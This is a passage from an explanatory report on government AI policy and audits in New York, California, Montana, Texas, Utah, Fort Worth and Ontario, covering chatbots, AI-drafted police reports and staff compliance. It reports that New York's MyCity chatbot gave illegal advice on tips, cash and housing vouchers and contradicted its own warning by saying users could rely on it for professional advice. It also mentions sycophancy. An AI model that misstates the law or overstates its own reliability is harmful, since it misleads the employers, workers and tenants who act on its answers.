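The document also labels its examples, sometimes oddly. Making pictures for an unreleased project with a free image generator and a personal account is "prohibited". Publishing AI-written answers to common questions on a city website, with no staff review or disclosure, is only "poor practice", although it seems more likely to mislead a resident. This is probably because the city already had binding cybersecurity policies, which ban personal accounts, but no comparable policy on accuracy. Outsiders can't easily read the cybersecurity policy for AI, because the guidance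 links to a copy on the staff intranet.

The 2025 version explains errors better than most guidance does. It warns of "context rot", in which a model given a very long input loses track of what came first, which is a good reason to expect omissions in an AI summary of a four-hour hearing. In the guidance's example of good practice, staff who summarize a public meeting with AI validate the draft, "including any dates, numbers, and stats", but that check would miss a speaker whom the summary left out.

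The new version also warns about sycophancy, but it no longer tells staff to validate content independently, so an employee could just ask the chatbot whether its answer was right. It acknowledges that checking can take so much work that it cancels the expected gain in productivity. The figures for hours saved in San José and Seattle may not fully account for that work.

The 2025 guidance asks agencies to consider whether AI output will influence policy, spending or services, and it recommends human review "especially" where content affects the public's rights or services. Unlike Boston, which bans AI from decisions about eligibility and job candidates, New York does not ban it from any particular decisions in either version of its guidance.

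### A chatbot for business owners

The 2024 guidance made an exception for chatbots in its review rule. If staff can't review each answer before the public sees it, the agency should have procedures for regularly assessing the answers' quality. New York already had such a chatbot on MyCity, an online portal for city services. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city had promised business owners "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its web pages.

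On 29 March 2024, a little over three weeks after the guidance took effect, The Markup and THE CITY published an investigation of the chatbot's errors. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) recounts that the chatbot told reporters businesses could take a cut of workers' tips or refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All of this is illegal, apart from rare exceptions for vouchers. The chatbot also failed to give the city's correct minimum wage.

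A city employee who knew labor law would have spotted the error in the answer about tips at once, but a restaurant owner who asks because he doesn't know the law is much less likely to notice it.

The city changed the warning on the chatbot's page within days. The new warning called the chatbot "a beta product" and told users to double-check its information through the links provided and not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. In effect, the city had passed the duty to verify from its staff to the public. But when The Markup asked the chatbot whether people could use it for professional business advice, it contradicted the warning and replied that they could.

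Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared it to the early days of MapQuest, the online map service, which also made mistakes and improved. The chatbot may well improve too, but until it does, employers who follow its wrong advice could take their workers' tips.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor, argued in Fortune (2024) that cities that replace a person with a chatbot lose accountability "while not getting anything in return". He has a point about accountability, because no employee had approved the answer about tips. But cities do get something in return, since a chatbot can answer questions when offices are closed. Los Angeles's chief information officer said the city avoided much of the risk by closely curating its chatbots' content and not using large language models for them.

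### How the City Comptroller tested the chatbot

New York's City Comptroller, an elected official who audits city agencies, published a performance audit of MyCity on 30 December 2025, the same day as the new staff guidance. The *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) deals mainly with the portal, which had cost more than $100 million, and covers the chatbot in a few pages.

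The auditors tested the chatbot with ordinary questions about city procedures, questions that journalists had already shown it getting wrong, inappropriate requests, and questions in languages other than English. They didn't publish the number of questions or wrong answers, and they cautioned that their results can't be projected to the chatbot's answers as a whole. The failures they found therefore can't be used to estimate how often the chatbot fails.

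The auditors asked the chatbot whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from its property line. The chatbot first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when they asked again. It gave no useful answer about a summer camp "for kid 5 year old", but a detailed one about a camp "for 5 year old kid". Even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the answer. The auditors worried that this would disadvantage people with learning disabilities or limited English, who are less likely to phrase a question in a way the chatbot can handle.

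The published examples are mostly refusals and inconsistent replies, unlike the false statements about the law in 2024. The city had apparently limited the questions that the chatbot would answer, which may have made it safer but less useful. The audit doesn't report whether the chatbot still gave the wrong answer about tips.

The city and the auditors also disagreed about how to measure the chatbot's performance. In its reply, which the New York City Comptroller (2025) printed in full, the Office of Technology and Innovation put accuracy at over 95 percent, with "nearly zero hallucinations" and negative feedback on about 2.25 percent of responses. The auditors recalculated accuracy for August 2025 as the share of all questions asked that got an answer the office considered accurate, and came to 84.8 to 92.7 percent.

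The auditors reported that 71 percent of users who rated an answer were dissatisfied. Both sides were probably counting the same clicks. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions, and 70 respondents rated an answer. Fifty of them clicked thumbs down, which is 71 percent of the ratings but about 2 percent of the questions. Neither figure is good evidence of accuracy, because most users rated nothing and some may like a wrong answer. For example, a shop owner who wants to refuse cash may well click thumbs up when the chatbot wrongly tells him he can.

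The office followed its 2024 guidance for chatbots by reviewing the answers every week. One report listed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered, and it had failed to answer 23 about government services, including one about who the mayor was. But the August report recorded no inconsistent answers, although the auditors easily found some by asking the same question twice. A weekly review also comes too late for anyone who has already acted on a wrong answer.

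The auditors recommended structured "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. The office disagreed with this and the audit's six other recommendations. It replied that it already did red-teaming, that the auditors had relied on isolated examples, and that generative AI may answer the same question differently each time. The objection about examples was reasonable, since the auditors published no error rate. But as evidence of its testing, the office supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test, which lacked the detail the auditors needed to judge whether anyone had looked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers.

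### The end of the beta test

Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams as mayor in January 2026, announced that month that he would shut the chatbot down. He called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), a member of his transition team had seen the newsrooms' reporting and suggested that cutting the chatbot could save money. By 4 February the city had taken it down and posted a notice on its page that the beta test had ended.

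The chatbot stayed online for almost two years after reporters first documented its errors. The press coverage and a budget gap seem to have ended it. The audit may have helped, but the mayor's spokesperson didn't mention it.

New York still has a busier chatbot that carries less of this risk, because staff can check every answer before residents see it. The Department of Youth and Community Development's chatbot gives preset answers about after-school and family programs, so it can't answer questions that nobody anticipated. It handles about 2,100 requests a day, according to Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026). That is nearly as many as the MyCity chatbot received in two months.

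### What agencies report under Local Law 35

Local Law 35 of 2022 requires every city agency to report each year on the algorithmic tools it uses to make or support decisions that affect the public. The list for 2025 has 86 tools at 19 agencies, up from 31 tools at 11 agencies in 2022, according to Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026). The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *LL35* (2026) presents these record numbers as evidence of growing transparency, but agencies may also be using more AI. Like San Francisco's inventory, the list depends on what each agency declares.

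Some of the entries are minor. Five city offices reported using ChatGPT for tasks such as social media captions, possible interview questions and emails. The Department of Environmental Protection reported using the free version of Google Gemini to create an image for an app icon. An employee would now have to do this through a city-managed account. Route Fifty's selection lists only that department and the city's emergency management agency as users of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

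Voice to Vision, a research project with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a more consequential entry. The Department of City Planning used it to group and summarize residents' comments on two neighborhood plans and put the results on public websites. ChatGPT had misread residents' comments in a similar task in Everett. New York's entry does not show that anyone compared the tool's summaries with the comments.

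### The State Comptroller's audits of the city

The State Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, is a separate official who can audit both the state and the city. His office's first audit of AI in New York City covered January 2019 to November 2022, ending just as ChatGPT appeared. The auditors sampled agencies including the police, the schools, child welfare and the buildings department. City & State's *State comptroller* (2023) reported that the auditors found the city lacked "an effective AI governance framework". Agencies had to report some of their AI tools, but they had no rules or guidance on how to use them.

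DiNapoli recommended that the city adopt a unified AI framework, identify gaps in its policies, and put policies in place to create an effective governance structure. In a follow-up published on 27 August 2026, his office reported that the city had only partially implemented each recommendation as of April. Smart Cities Dive reports that the Office of Technology and Innovation still hadn't finished setting requirements for approving AI tools, creating procedures to monitor accuracy and bias, or defining acceptable use.

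The city had made some progress by defining its terms, issuing the generative AI guidance, setting up a steering committee and starting a process for assessing the risks of AI tools. But that process was still in development, and agencies took part on a "consultative or voluntary basis", according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). An agency with a risky tool could therefore skip the assessment without breaking a rule, and one that didn't report a tool might never hear from anyone about it. The city also had no formal process for the public to raise concerns about AI.

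The Office of Technology and Innovation replied that it was reviewing the recommendations and pointed to the record number of tools on its latest list. That is a weak answer to the auditors' concern that agencies compile the list themselves, because a longer list could still be missing many tools.

These findings mostly concern whether the city has rules and structures. They don't show whether a caseworker at the child welfare agency checks an AI draft before she signs it, which she might or might not do whatever rules her agency has. The City Comptroller's tests of the chatbot went further by examining actual output, but no employee had handled that output. Auditors in Fort Worth and Ontario came closer to testing what staff do.

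### Four state agencies and an eight-page policy

New York State's own AI policy is the Office of Information Technology Services' *Acceptable Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024). In April 2025, DiNapoli's office published an audit of that policy and of four state agencies. The agencies were the Office for the Aging and the departments of Corrections and Community Supervision, Motor Vehicles, and Transportation, according to Bay News 9 (2025). DiNapoli mentioned monitoring prisoners' phone calls as one use of AI.

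The state's eight-page policy has two sentences on bias, according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*. The auditors also found little training and no inventory of the state's AI systems. Of the four agencies, only Motor Vehicles had a policy that required review, but no specific procedures to enforce the requirement.

That last finding matters for any rule that requires human judgement. Suppose software flags a prisoner's phone call as suspicious. A careful officer would listen to the recording before acting on the flag. But if his department has no written rule about reviewing flags and hasn't trained him on the software's errors, he may not realize he should listen first, and a supervisor would have no standard to judge him by.

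The auditors recommended seven changes, including a stronger state policy, training and regular audits. The technology office and several of the agencies said they would adopt or consider them. Motor Vehicles disputed some of the findings but agreed to make changes. DiNapoli also planned to propose a law requiring independent audits of AI systems.

### The Office of Algorithmic Accountability

In November 2025 New York City's council unanimously passed the GUARD Act, a package of bills to strengthen oversight of the city's AI tools. Route Fifty's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025) counted it as at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city's algorithms. The New York City Council (2025) described three main parts. One bill creates an independent office, now usually called the Office of Algorithmic Accountability, to audit and regulate agencies' AI tools and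 investigate complaints from the public. Another requires citywide standards for fairness testing, privacy, transparency and independent evaluation. The third requires the office to publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed before agencies start using them.

The office could fix several of the problems the state auditors found, particularly the voluntary risk assessments and the lack of a complaints process. It might also have stopped the MyCity chatbot. Reporters found the errors about tips and cash by asking simple questions that any employer might ask, so a competent assessment before launch would probably have found them too.

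It is less likely to improve how employees check their work. Even a thorough assessment of Copilot wouldn't show how carefully staff used it unless the office also examined finished documents.

The city was supposed to create the office by June 2026. In July, McDonough (2026) reported in *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* that it was overdue. City Hall said over the summer that the work was moving ahead and that the budget included six positions, but it had announced nothing further by the time of the state's follow-up audit. If six employees divided the tools on the 2025 list evenly, each would have about fourteen to review, not counting any that agencies had failed to report.

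## State laws that turn the rules into legal duties

New York City's guidance for staff is mostly advice, and a city with stricter rules can loosen them, as San José did. A state law is harder to weaken, because the legislature has to vote to change it, and it can bind every town in the state. California, Montana, Texas and Utah passed five such laws in 2024 and 2025. Three cover government work in general, and two cover reports that police officers draft with AI.

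| Law | Who must comply | What triggers the duty | Main exemptions | Enforcement and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 896 | State agencies | Using generative AI to communicate directly with a person about services or benefits | None | None in the act |
| Montana HB 178 | State and local government | Publishing AI material, running a public AI interface, or getting an AI recommendation or decision that could affect someone's rights | No label on material that a trained official has reviewed, or where it could harm a criminal investigation | None in the act |
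| Texas HB 3512 | State agencies and local governments | Employing people who use a computer for at least a quarter of their duties | Yearly training optional for most school district staff | Local audits, repayment of certain state grants |
| California SB 524 | State and local agencies that employ peace officers | Using AI to draft a report from camera recordings or an officer's dictation | Other AI tools | None in the section |
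| Utah SB 180 | Law enforcement agencies | Using generative AI for any part of a police report or record | None | Possible discipline by the agency's head |

### California's notice on state letters

SB 896, which AGORA's *California SB 896 Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2024) reproduces in full, requires state agencies to tell people when generative AI produced a message about government services or benefits. The disclaimer goes at the start of a letter or email. It must stay visible throughout a chatbot conversation or video, and the caller must hear it at the beginning and end of a phone call. As in San Francisco, the agency must also explain how to reach a human employee.

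The rule fits chatbots better than it fits letters. Suppose a clerk at a state benefits office uses Copilot to draft an email explaining why a payment is late, then rewrites half of it and sends it. The act doesn't exempt text that an employee has reviewed, so the cautious reading is that her email needs the disclaimer. But the disclaimer must indicate that the communication "was generated by GenAI", which poorly describes an email she half wrote. Her department could argue that the act covers only messages sent more or less as the software wrote them.

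Legislators may revisit the rule. According to CalMatters' *AB 2412* (2026), a bill on state agencies' public communications was still in committee in late June, when its author had a hearing canceled. There seems to be no public count of how many state letters carry the notice.

### Montana: review it or label it

Montana's bill would originally have required disclosure of AI in anything the government publishes, which critics thought too broad, according to Murphy's *Conversations begin on government use of AI at Montana Legislature* (2025). The enrolled text, the Montana Legislature's *HB 178* (2025), requires a label only if no "human in an appropriate responsible position" has reviewed the material. The governor signed the bill on 5 May 2025, according to the Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), and it took effect that October.

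This is close to the argument Bellingham's IT director made against labels, but Montana also requires the reviewer to have "reasonable training in the uses and limitations" of AI and the power to change or reject its use. This gives small towns a good reason to train their staff. If a town has never trained its clerk, her review doesn't count, and the town must label an AI-written flood notice even if she checked every word.

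The law doesn't define "reviewed" or require a record of the review, so a trained clerk's quick glance exempts the town from labeling as much as a careful check does. A resident who sees no label can't tell whether someone reviewed the notice or the town forgot the label. The duty applies to material that a government "publishes", which probably excludes a reply to one person, such as the email about snow that Bre Garcia received in Everett.

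Chatbots on government websites always need a disclosure. Police officers investigating crimes don't have to disclose AI use if doing so might endanger someone, tip off a suspect or damage the case in certain other ways.

Montana's human-judgement rule is stronger than most city versions. If an AI system produces a recommendation or decision that could affect a person's rights, duties or privileges, a trained official with the power to reject it must review it. San José bans certain automated decisions "with no meaningful human oversight" but doesn't define "meaningful". Montana's rule specifies who can do the review but not what they must look at, so an official who approves a benefits denial after reading only the software's summary of the file would arguably comply.

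The act also bans some uses, including manipulating people's behavior, classifying them in ways that lead to unlawful discrimination, and most surveillance of public spaces. It sets no penalty and puts no agency in charge of enforcement. A resident might find another legal way to challenge a decision that nobody reviewed, but she would first have to learn that the review never happened.

### Texas: required training, with money at stake

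The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3512* requires yearly AI training for elected and appointed state officials and for state employees who use a computer for at least 25 percent of their duties. Local officials and employees must take the training if they meet the same 25 percent threshold and have access to their government's systems. The law applies to local governments of any size, including Fort Worth. It contains no duty to check or disclose anything. It took effect in September 2025, and the state's Department of Information Resources must certify at least five training courses each year.

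A certified course must teach how AI may be used in a public employee's work and "best practices on literacy" in operating it. It must also be as long as the state's cybersecurity training. The law doesn't mention invented citations, omissions or reviewing output. A good course would cover all three, but one that mostly taught employees to write better prompts might still be certified.

Texas did much more than the other states to make its duty enforceable. Each local government must report how many people completed the training and require periodic audits. A city or county that applies for a grant under the state's criminal justice grant chapter must certify that it complied. If the state finds that it didn't, the city or county must repay an amount equal to the grant and can't get another for two years. The state can tie grants to training because there is a record of who completed it.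 This penalty doesn't affect a town that never applies for these grants.

Texas also passed SB 1964, which sets disclosure requirements for public-facing government AI, according to Educate Texas' *Texas Artificial Intelligence Policy Landscape* (2025).

### How software drafts a police report

An officer who makes an arrest or takes a complaint must write a narrative of what happened. Prosecutors use it to decide on charges, and judges may use it to decide whether to hold someone before trial. The best-known product for drafting these narratives is Draft One, from Axon, which also makes Tasers and body cameras. KVPR (2025) reported that police in Fresno, California, use it.

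According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), software transcribes the body camera audio. The officer picks the recording, enters the incident type, and can type or dictate extra details. A language model then writes a narrative of up to about 800 words, with bracketed gaps for details missing from the audio. The officer fills the gaps, corrects the text, types his name under a statement that he has reviewed it, and submits the report or copies it into another system.

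Draft One works from audio, so it leaves out whatever nobody said aloud. If a suspect silently hands over a knife, the draft may not mention it unless the officer described it at the time or adds it later. The model can also draw a false inference from something a person did say, and a police report with that kind of mistake would still read smoothly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025) recounts testimony about a medical tool that described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles in the yard.

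Axon's report-drafting software has safeguards that departments can switch on or off. By default it won't draft reports on felonies or arrests, though a department can allow both. It can insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy ring of trained squirrels, and block the report until the officer removes them. It can also require the officer to change 10 to 40 percent of the words. These last two checks should catch an officer who doesn't read the draft at all. They are poor tests of accuracy, since an absurd sentence is much easier to spot than a statement credited to the wrong witness, and moving words around counts as changing them.

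The committee cited the only randomized trial on whether AI drafting saves officers time, which is its main selling point. The trial found no measurable difference in how long officers took to write reports. The committee suggested that careful review may use up the time that drafting saves.

The prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept report narratives produced with AI's help. In a memo partly published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, the office cited "legitimate concerns about some of the products on the market now" but left open the possibility of reconsidering as the technology improves. Washington's guidelines on AI labels are only advice, but police have a strong reason to follow this memo because they need the prosecutors to take their cases.

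In Santa Clara County, California, the district attorney took a milder line and suggested that police disclose Draft One in each report.

### The label and the signature

Utah acted first with SB 180, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took effect in May 2025. A report or other police record that an officer made partly with generative AI must contain a disclaimer, and its author must certify having "read and reviewed" it for accuracy. The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reported that the bill's sponsor, Stephanie Pitcher, a former prosecutor, knew of no department in the state using such tools when she began thinking about the bill.

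Every agency must also have a policy that lists the permitted tools and tasks, explains why review matters, and warns that breaking the policy may lead to discipline. The agency's head decides on that discipline, and a chief who wants reports done quickly may not look hard for officers who only skim them.

California's SB 524, now *Penal Code section 13663*, took effect in January 2026 and applies to about 600 agencies. Each agency needs a policy requiring AI-drafted reports to name the program and state that the officer wrote the report "either fully or in part using artificial intelligence". Officers must also sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts "are true and correct". This goes further than Utah's requirement, under which officers verify only that they read the report.

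Utah's law covers more tools than California's, however. An officer in Salt Lake City who types notes into ChatGPT and asks for a narrative must disclose it. In California the same officer probably doesn't have to, because the law applies only to systems that work from camera recordings or from a dictated report. The Peace Officers Research Association of California, a police group, had objected that officers might break the law by using a spell-checker. California's definition makes that unlikely, but it also excludes some ordinary ways of writing a report with a chatbot.

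The association also argued that the label would make reports look less reliable and give defense lawyers something to exploit. That may well happen. But the public defenders who sponsored the bill replied that prosecutors usually rely almost entirely on the police report and do no investigation of their own. If the report is that important, its readers should know how the officer produced it.

A label also helps auditors find the reports. EFF asked police departments for their Draft One reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, which required a disclosure in each report, searched for "draft one" and found more than 3,000 from about four months. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, had no such text to search for and replied that they couldn't make a list.

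### Why California keeps the first draft

California also requires the agency to keep the first AI draft and an audit trail for as long as it keeps the official report, while Utah requires neither. The audit trail must show who used the AI and which recordings the AI drew on.

A reviewer who has the AI's draft can see what the officer changed, while a signature shows only that he claims to have checked the report. Suppose a driver says "yeah" during a roadside conversation just to show that he is listening. EFF worries that the software could take this for agreement or a confession. If the draft says the driver admitted drinking and the signed report leaves that out, the officer caught the error. If the sentence is still there, a defense lawyer can play the recording and show that the officer signed a mistake the software had made. If the sentence appears only in the signed report, the officer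 added it and can't blame the AI.

If the draft and the report are identical, either the draft was right or nobody checked it, and the reviewer has to check the recording to find out which. The audit trail matters because it identifies that recording.

None of the city policies described earlier requires staff to keep an AI draft alongside the final document. A city that kept first drafts of its most important documents, such as benefit denials, could check its staff's work in the same way, without relying on whatever chat logs survive.

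When California was considering the bill, Draft One didn't keep drafts. The text disappeared when the officer closed the window. An Axon product manager said the company designed it this way because it didn't want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers. EFF predicted that Axon would have to change the product, officers would have to save drafts themselves, or departments would have to stop using it.

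Citing new legislation, Axon announced a draft retention feature for Draft One, scheduled for December 2025. The feature is off by default, and a California department that leaves it off will break the law unless it saves the drafts another way. Another optional setting deletes each draft along with the body camera footage. Axon warns departments not to use this setting if they must keep reports longer than footage, but an administrator could easily miss the warning.

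Even a properly kept draft may not show who wrote what. Officers can type or dictate details before the software writes the draft, and Axon doesn't store what they entered. The saved "AI draft" may therefore contain the officer's own claims, which a reviewer can't separate from the model's text without replaying the recording. A July 2025 version of the bill would have required the audit trail to identify anyone who changed the report, but the final law doesn't. If a sergeant rewrites a paragraph, comparing the draft with the final report shows the change but not necessarily who made it.

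The amendments seem to have reduced opposition. By September, the bill analysis *SB 524* (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025) listed only two opponents, the sheriffs' offices of Riverside and San Bernardino counties.

### Who checks whether police comply

SB 524 has no penalty of its own, and it doesn't require anyone to compare the drafts with the reports. Enforcement will probably depend on defense lawyers who ask for the drafts. They have a strong motive to look for errors, but they will see only the drafts from their own cases. A department that wanted to know how well its officers edit would have to compare a sample of drafts and reports itself.

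Departments have begun to pass these rules on to their staff. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists staff duties, including keeping the draft. It calls for the disclosure on every page, which is slightly stricter than the final version of the law, which also allows it in the body of the text. Axon's Draft One can insert a disclosure automatically, but officers can delete it before they submit the report. The audit log would still record that they had used the software.

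The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), a bill from Pitcher, would have required the state's departments to post their AI policies publicly. The Senate passed it 28 to 0 in February, but the House sent it back without passing it when the session ended in March, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026).

There appear to be no public audits of compliance with either police law, and no public figures for the reports' error rate or how much officers edit them. Axon may have some of this information. A June 2025 company document (Axon, 2025) describes a process in which Axon uses a language model to compare the Draft One text with the final submitted report, so that no employee has to read either one.

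## Fort Worth and Ontario: two audits of how staff use AI

California's police departments must keep the AI drafts that show how much an officer changed. Most other public employees leave no comparable record, so auditors checking whether they follow an AI policy usually have to question them, watch them work or look at network traffic. Auditors in Fort Worth, Texas, questioned and watched employees and reported no breaches of the city's policy. Auditors in Ontario, Canada, examined network records and found that staff mostly used generative AI websites the province had not approved. The audits' methods may explain these different findings as much as the employees' behavior does.

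### Fort Worth's policy and its leftover copy

Fort Worth, a city of about a million people, introduced its generative AI policy on 18 December 2023. According to the Fort Worth Department of Internal Audit's *Artificial Intelligence Audit* (2026), the policy required employees to disclose and cite AI-generated work, keep city information confidential, and review output for "accuracy, quality, completeness, and appropriateness". It also required AI platforms to go through the same privacy, compliance and security review as other software.

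The word "completeness" makes this verification rule broader than most, because it covers omissions as well as false statements.

The IT department replaced the policy on 19 December 2025. The new version also covers other kinds of AI, adds training requirements, and warns staff that anything they enter into an AI system may be subject to the Texas Public Information Act. Staff who use AI to take meeting notes must make sure everyone present knows and consents. Employees don't have to notify their supervisor when they use a city-authorized AI tool built into an approved product.

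In February 2026 the auditors found that employees could still open the 2023 version online. Anyone relying on it would not learn that they need consent for AI notes. The 2023 version also stated that it covered contractors and anyone else on the city's network, but the new version omits that sentence. IT staff told the auditors that contractors were still covered, though a contractor could not tell this from the new policy.

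Fort Worth employees don't have to acknowledge the policy either. The city posted it on the staff intranet and announced it in an internal newsletter, but it is not part of the personnel rules, which employees must acknowledge and accept. If the city had required a signed form, as Sonoma County does, its auditors could at least have counted how many employees had signed.

### Eighteen departments, and four that didn't answer

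The auditors surveyed 27 of the city's 28 departments in the summer of 2025, leaving out only their own. Fifteen answered at first, and the auditors interviewed all of them. In the end, 18 departments said they used AI, five said they did not, and four never replied.

ChatGPT was by far the most common tool, in use at 17 of the 18 departments. Six departments used AI only for routine work such as emails and memos. The other 12 had more varied uses:

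| Department | What staff used AI for | An error that could matter |
|---|---|---|
| City Attorney's Office | Finding similar cases, and cross-checking a position it had already reached | An invented case, or a chatbot that simply agrees |
| Neighborhood Services | Summarizing state bills and grant rules | A missing condition or deadline |
| Human Resources | Identifying areas of complaint in an employee survey | A complaint that the tool overlooks or misreads |
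| Municipal Court | Finding information to justify budget requests | One-sided or invented support |
| Emergency Management | Transcribing, translating and summarizing 911 calls | A wrong address or a mistranslated symptom |

The third column is not from the audit, which describes the uses without discussing what could go wrong in each.

A survey of departments is a weak way to find out what individual employees do, because the person who fills in the form may not know which websites colleagues have open. The Water Department, for example, reported no AI use, although its staff had served on the task force that revised the AI policy. That could well be true, since a department can help write rules for tools it doesn't use, but the auditors don't describe any check on the five departments that answered no. Development Services, which also had staff on the task force, is listed as neither a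 user nor a non-user, so it was presumably one of the four departments that did not reply.

The 12 departments with more varied uses named 26 products. Some are specialized, such as a program that predicts which storm drains are likely to fail. Others are surprising in a city office. Park and Recreation listed Replika, a companion chatbot, and Neighborhood Services listed Suno, which generates songs. The Fort Worth Lab, which does research for the City Manager's Office, listed Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

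These may have been harmless experiments, but the policy required each platform to go through the city's review. The auditors don't report whether any of the 26 had been reviewed, and they left the question of free versus purchased software to a later audit of software costs. Their finding that staff complied with the policy therefore gives little assurance that staff used only reviewed tools.

### How the auditors found "no exceptions"

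The Fort Worth Department of Internal Audit "identified no exceptions to established policy". In the departments they sampled, the auditors found no staff using AI with confidential or personal information, except in the police and emergency departments, which have a platform built for 911 calls. They also concluded that employees reviewed AI output for accuracy and completeness.

The auditors based that second conclusion on asking employees what they did, watching them create documents with AI, having them demonstrate how they worked, and looking at some finished materials. But the report doesn't give the number of departments sampled, employees observed or documents reviewed, or describe anyone comparing a document with its sources.

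A demonstration is good evidence that an employee knows how to check a draft, but much weaker evidence that she does so when she is busy, because almost anyone will check carefully while an auditor is watching.

The missing numbers matter too. Without a sample size, a reader can't tell whether "no exceptions" means that errors were rare or that the auditors checked very few documents. Suppose one AI-assisted memo in 20 contains an error that the employee missed. An auditor who checked ten memos at random, and never overlooked an error, would find nothing wrong about 60 percent of the time. She would need to check about 59 memos to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error.

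The evidence on disclosure is somewhat better. The auditors saw evidence that employees had told their supervisors which AI systems they used and that, "in some instances", supervisors had reviewed both what staff entered and what the systems produced. A supervisor who knows that ChatGPT drafted a memo can at least decide to check it more closely. The auditors do not report whether residents were told.

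The main difficulty, which the auditors acknowledged, is that AI use can be hard to track because "it is sometimes hard to differentiate AI from work of an employee/human". An employee who tells her supervisor she uses ChatGPT gives the auditors a document to examine, but they will probably miss a colleague who doesn't disclose it. The sample may therefore overrepresent the most careful staff. The 2025 policy could make this worse because employees no longer have to disclose AI built into approved products.

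The auditors set out to determine whether the city had written procedures and to assess how it used AI, not to measure errors. The period they covered, October 2023 to March 2025, ended before the city's AI Governance Board and AI Review Committee first met in February 2026. They called on the city to make training mandatory, communicate the policy better, and keep the two new bodies operating.

Fort Worth was waiting for Texas to certify at least five AI courses before starting the training that state law requires. Texas had certified 57 programs by May 2026, according to the trade outlet Industry Insider.

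### What Ontario's network records showed

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) is a useful comparison because the auditors did not have to rely on what staff told them. American state and city rules don't apply in Ontario, a Canadian province with about 55,000 public servants, but its employees use the same chatbots for much the same work.

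Since October 2024, all of Ontario's public servants have had access to Microsoft Copilot Chat, the only generative AI website the province has approved. The ministry responsible for government technology runs Microsoft Defender, a security tool that scans the government's network for AI websites. Defender scores each site from zero to ten, and a lower score means a higher risk that data will leak.

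Between April and August 2025, about 12,000 employees visited roughly 400 AI-related websites. The auditors classed 244 of these sites as unsafe or unsecured because they scored five or lower. About 15 percent of the low-scoring sites were unrelated to work and contained inappropriate content. The ministry had not blocked many of the unsafe sites on government devices.

The auditors also compared use of Copilot Chat with use of other popular generative AI websites. From 22 April to 18 August, the other sites accounted for 94 percent of the combined use.

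These figures measure different things, so together they don't show that nearly all of Ontario's AI use was unsafe. The 244 is a count of websites, and one employee may have opened some of them once by accident. The 94 percent is a share of use, although the auditors don't explain whether that means visits, time or data. It includes any popular site other than Copilot Chat, whatever its security score.

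It is also unclear how many employees broke a rule. The province had approved only one tool but did not block the others, and the training that warned staff against public AI tools was optional. Only 1,800 employees, or 3 percent, had completed that course by August 2025, more than a year and a half after it began. At least 10,200 of the 12,000 who visited AI websites had therefore not finished it.

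The auditors thought the course was good. It covers misinformation, bias and which data staff may enter into Copilot. But Ontario had trouble getting employees to take it.

### What Microsoft Defender can and can't record

Defender records which AI sites staff visit, how many employees visit them, and the network address of each device. It also records the length of a question or the size of an uploaded file, but not the contents of either. The auditors found that the ministry had no way to monitor what staff did on the sites, including whether they uploaded personal information.

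If an employee uploads a large file to an unapproved chatbot, Defender can show that she sent it and how big it was, but not whether it was a published report on road safety or a spreadsheet of health card numbers. The auditor would need the file itself to know whether she had exposed anyone's data. The audit therefore describes a risk of exposure and doesn't report a confirmed leak from this group of employees.

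The records are even less informative about accuracy. An employee who asked ChatGPT to summarize a public regulation, checked every clause against the original and found two omissions would count toward the 94 percent. A colleague who pasted an unread Copilot summary into a briefing for a minister would count toward the 6 percent. The first employee chose the worse tool for data protection, but her summary is much more likely to be right.

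Even the 6 percent may include some unprotected use. Copilot Chat turns on its data protection automatically in Microsoft Edge, where staff are already signed in, but employees who open it in Chrome or Firefox without signing in can bypass that protection. As in Lexington, the monitoring would also miss the use of ChatGPT on a personal phone.

The ministry agreed with the auditors' recommendations on staff use. It said it had since blocked high-risk AI sites and that Copilot Chat had reached about 23,000 monthly users. The auditors have not verified these claims and will follow up in two years. The new figure can't be compared with the earlier 6 percent, because someone who opens Copilot once a month and ChatGPT every day still counts as a monthly Copilot user.

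Ontario had no general list of banned uses of AI, so its auditors could not have tested a human-judgement rule like Boston's. A 2024 law allows the province to prohibit certain uses by regulation, but the auditors found that the ministry had not identified any that should be prohibited.

### The errors that Ontario did measure

One part of the Ontario audit includes error counts, but from tests of products rather than from staff work. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, was choosing AI scribes, which listen to a medical appointment and write up the notes. It gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings. Medical professionals then judged whether each product's notes were accurate and complete.

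All 20 products that the agency approved had made errors of some kind:

| Error in the notes | Approved products |
|---|---|
| Missed key details about mental health in at least one test | 17 of 20 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Invented information or treatment suggestions | 9 of 20 |
| Missed mental health issues or key details in both tests | 6 of 20 |

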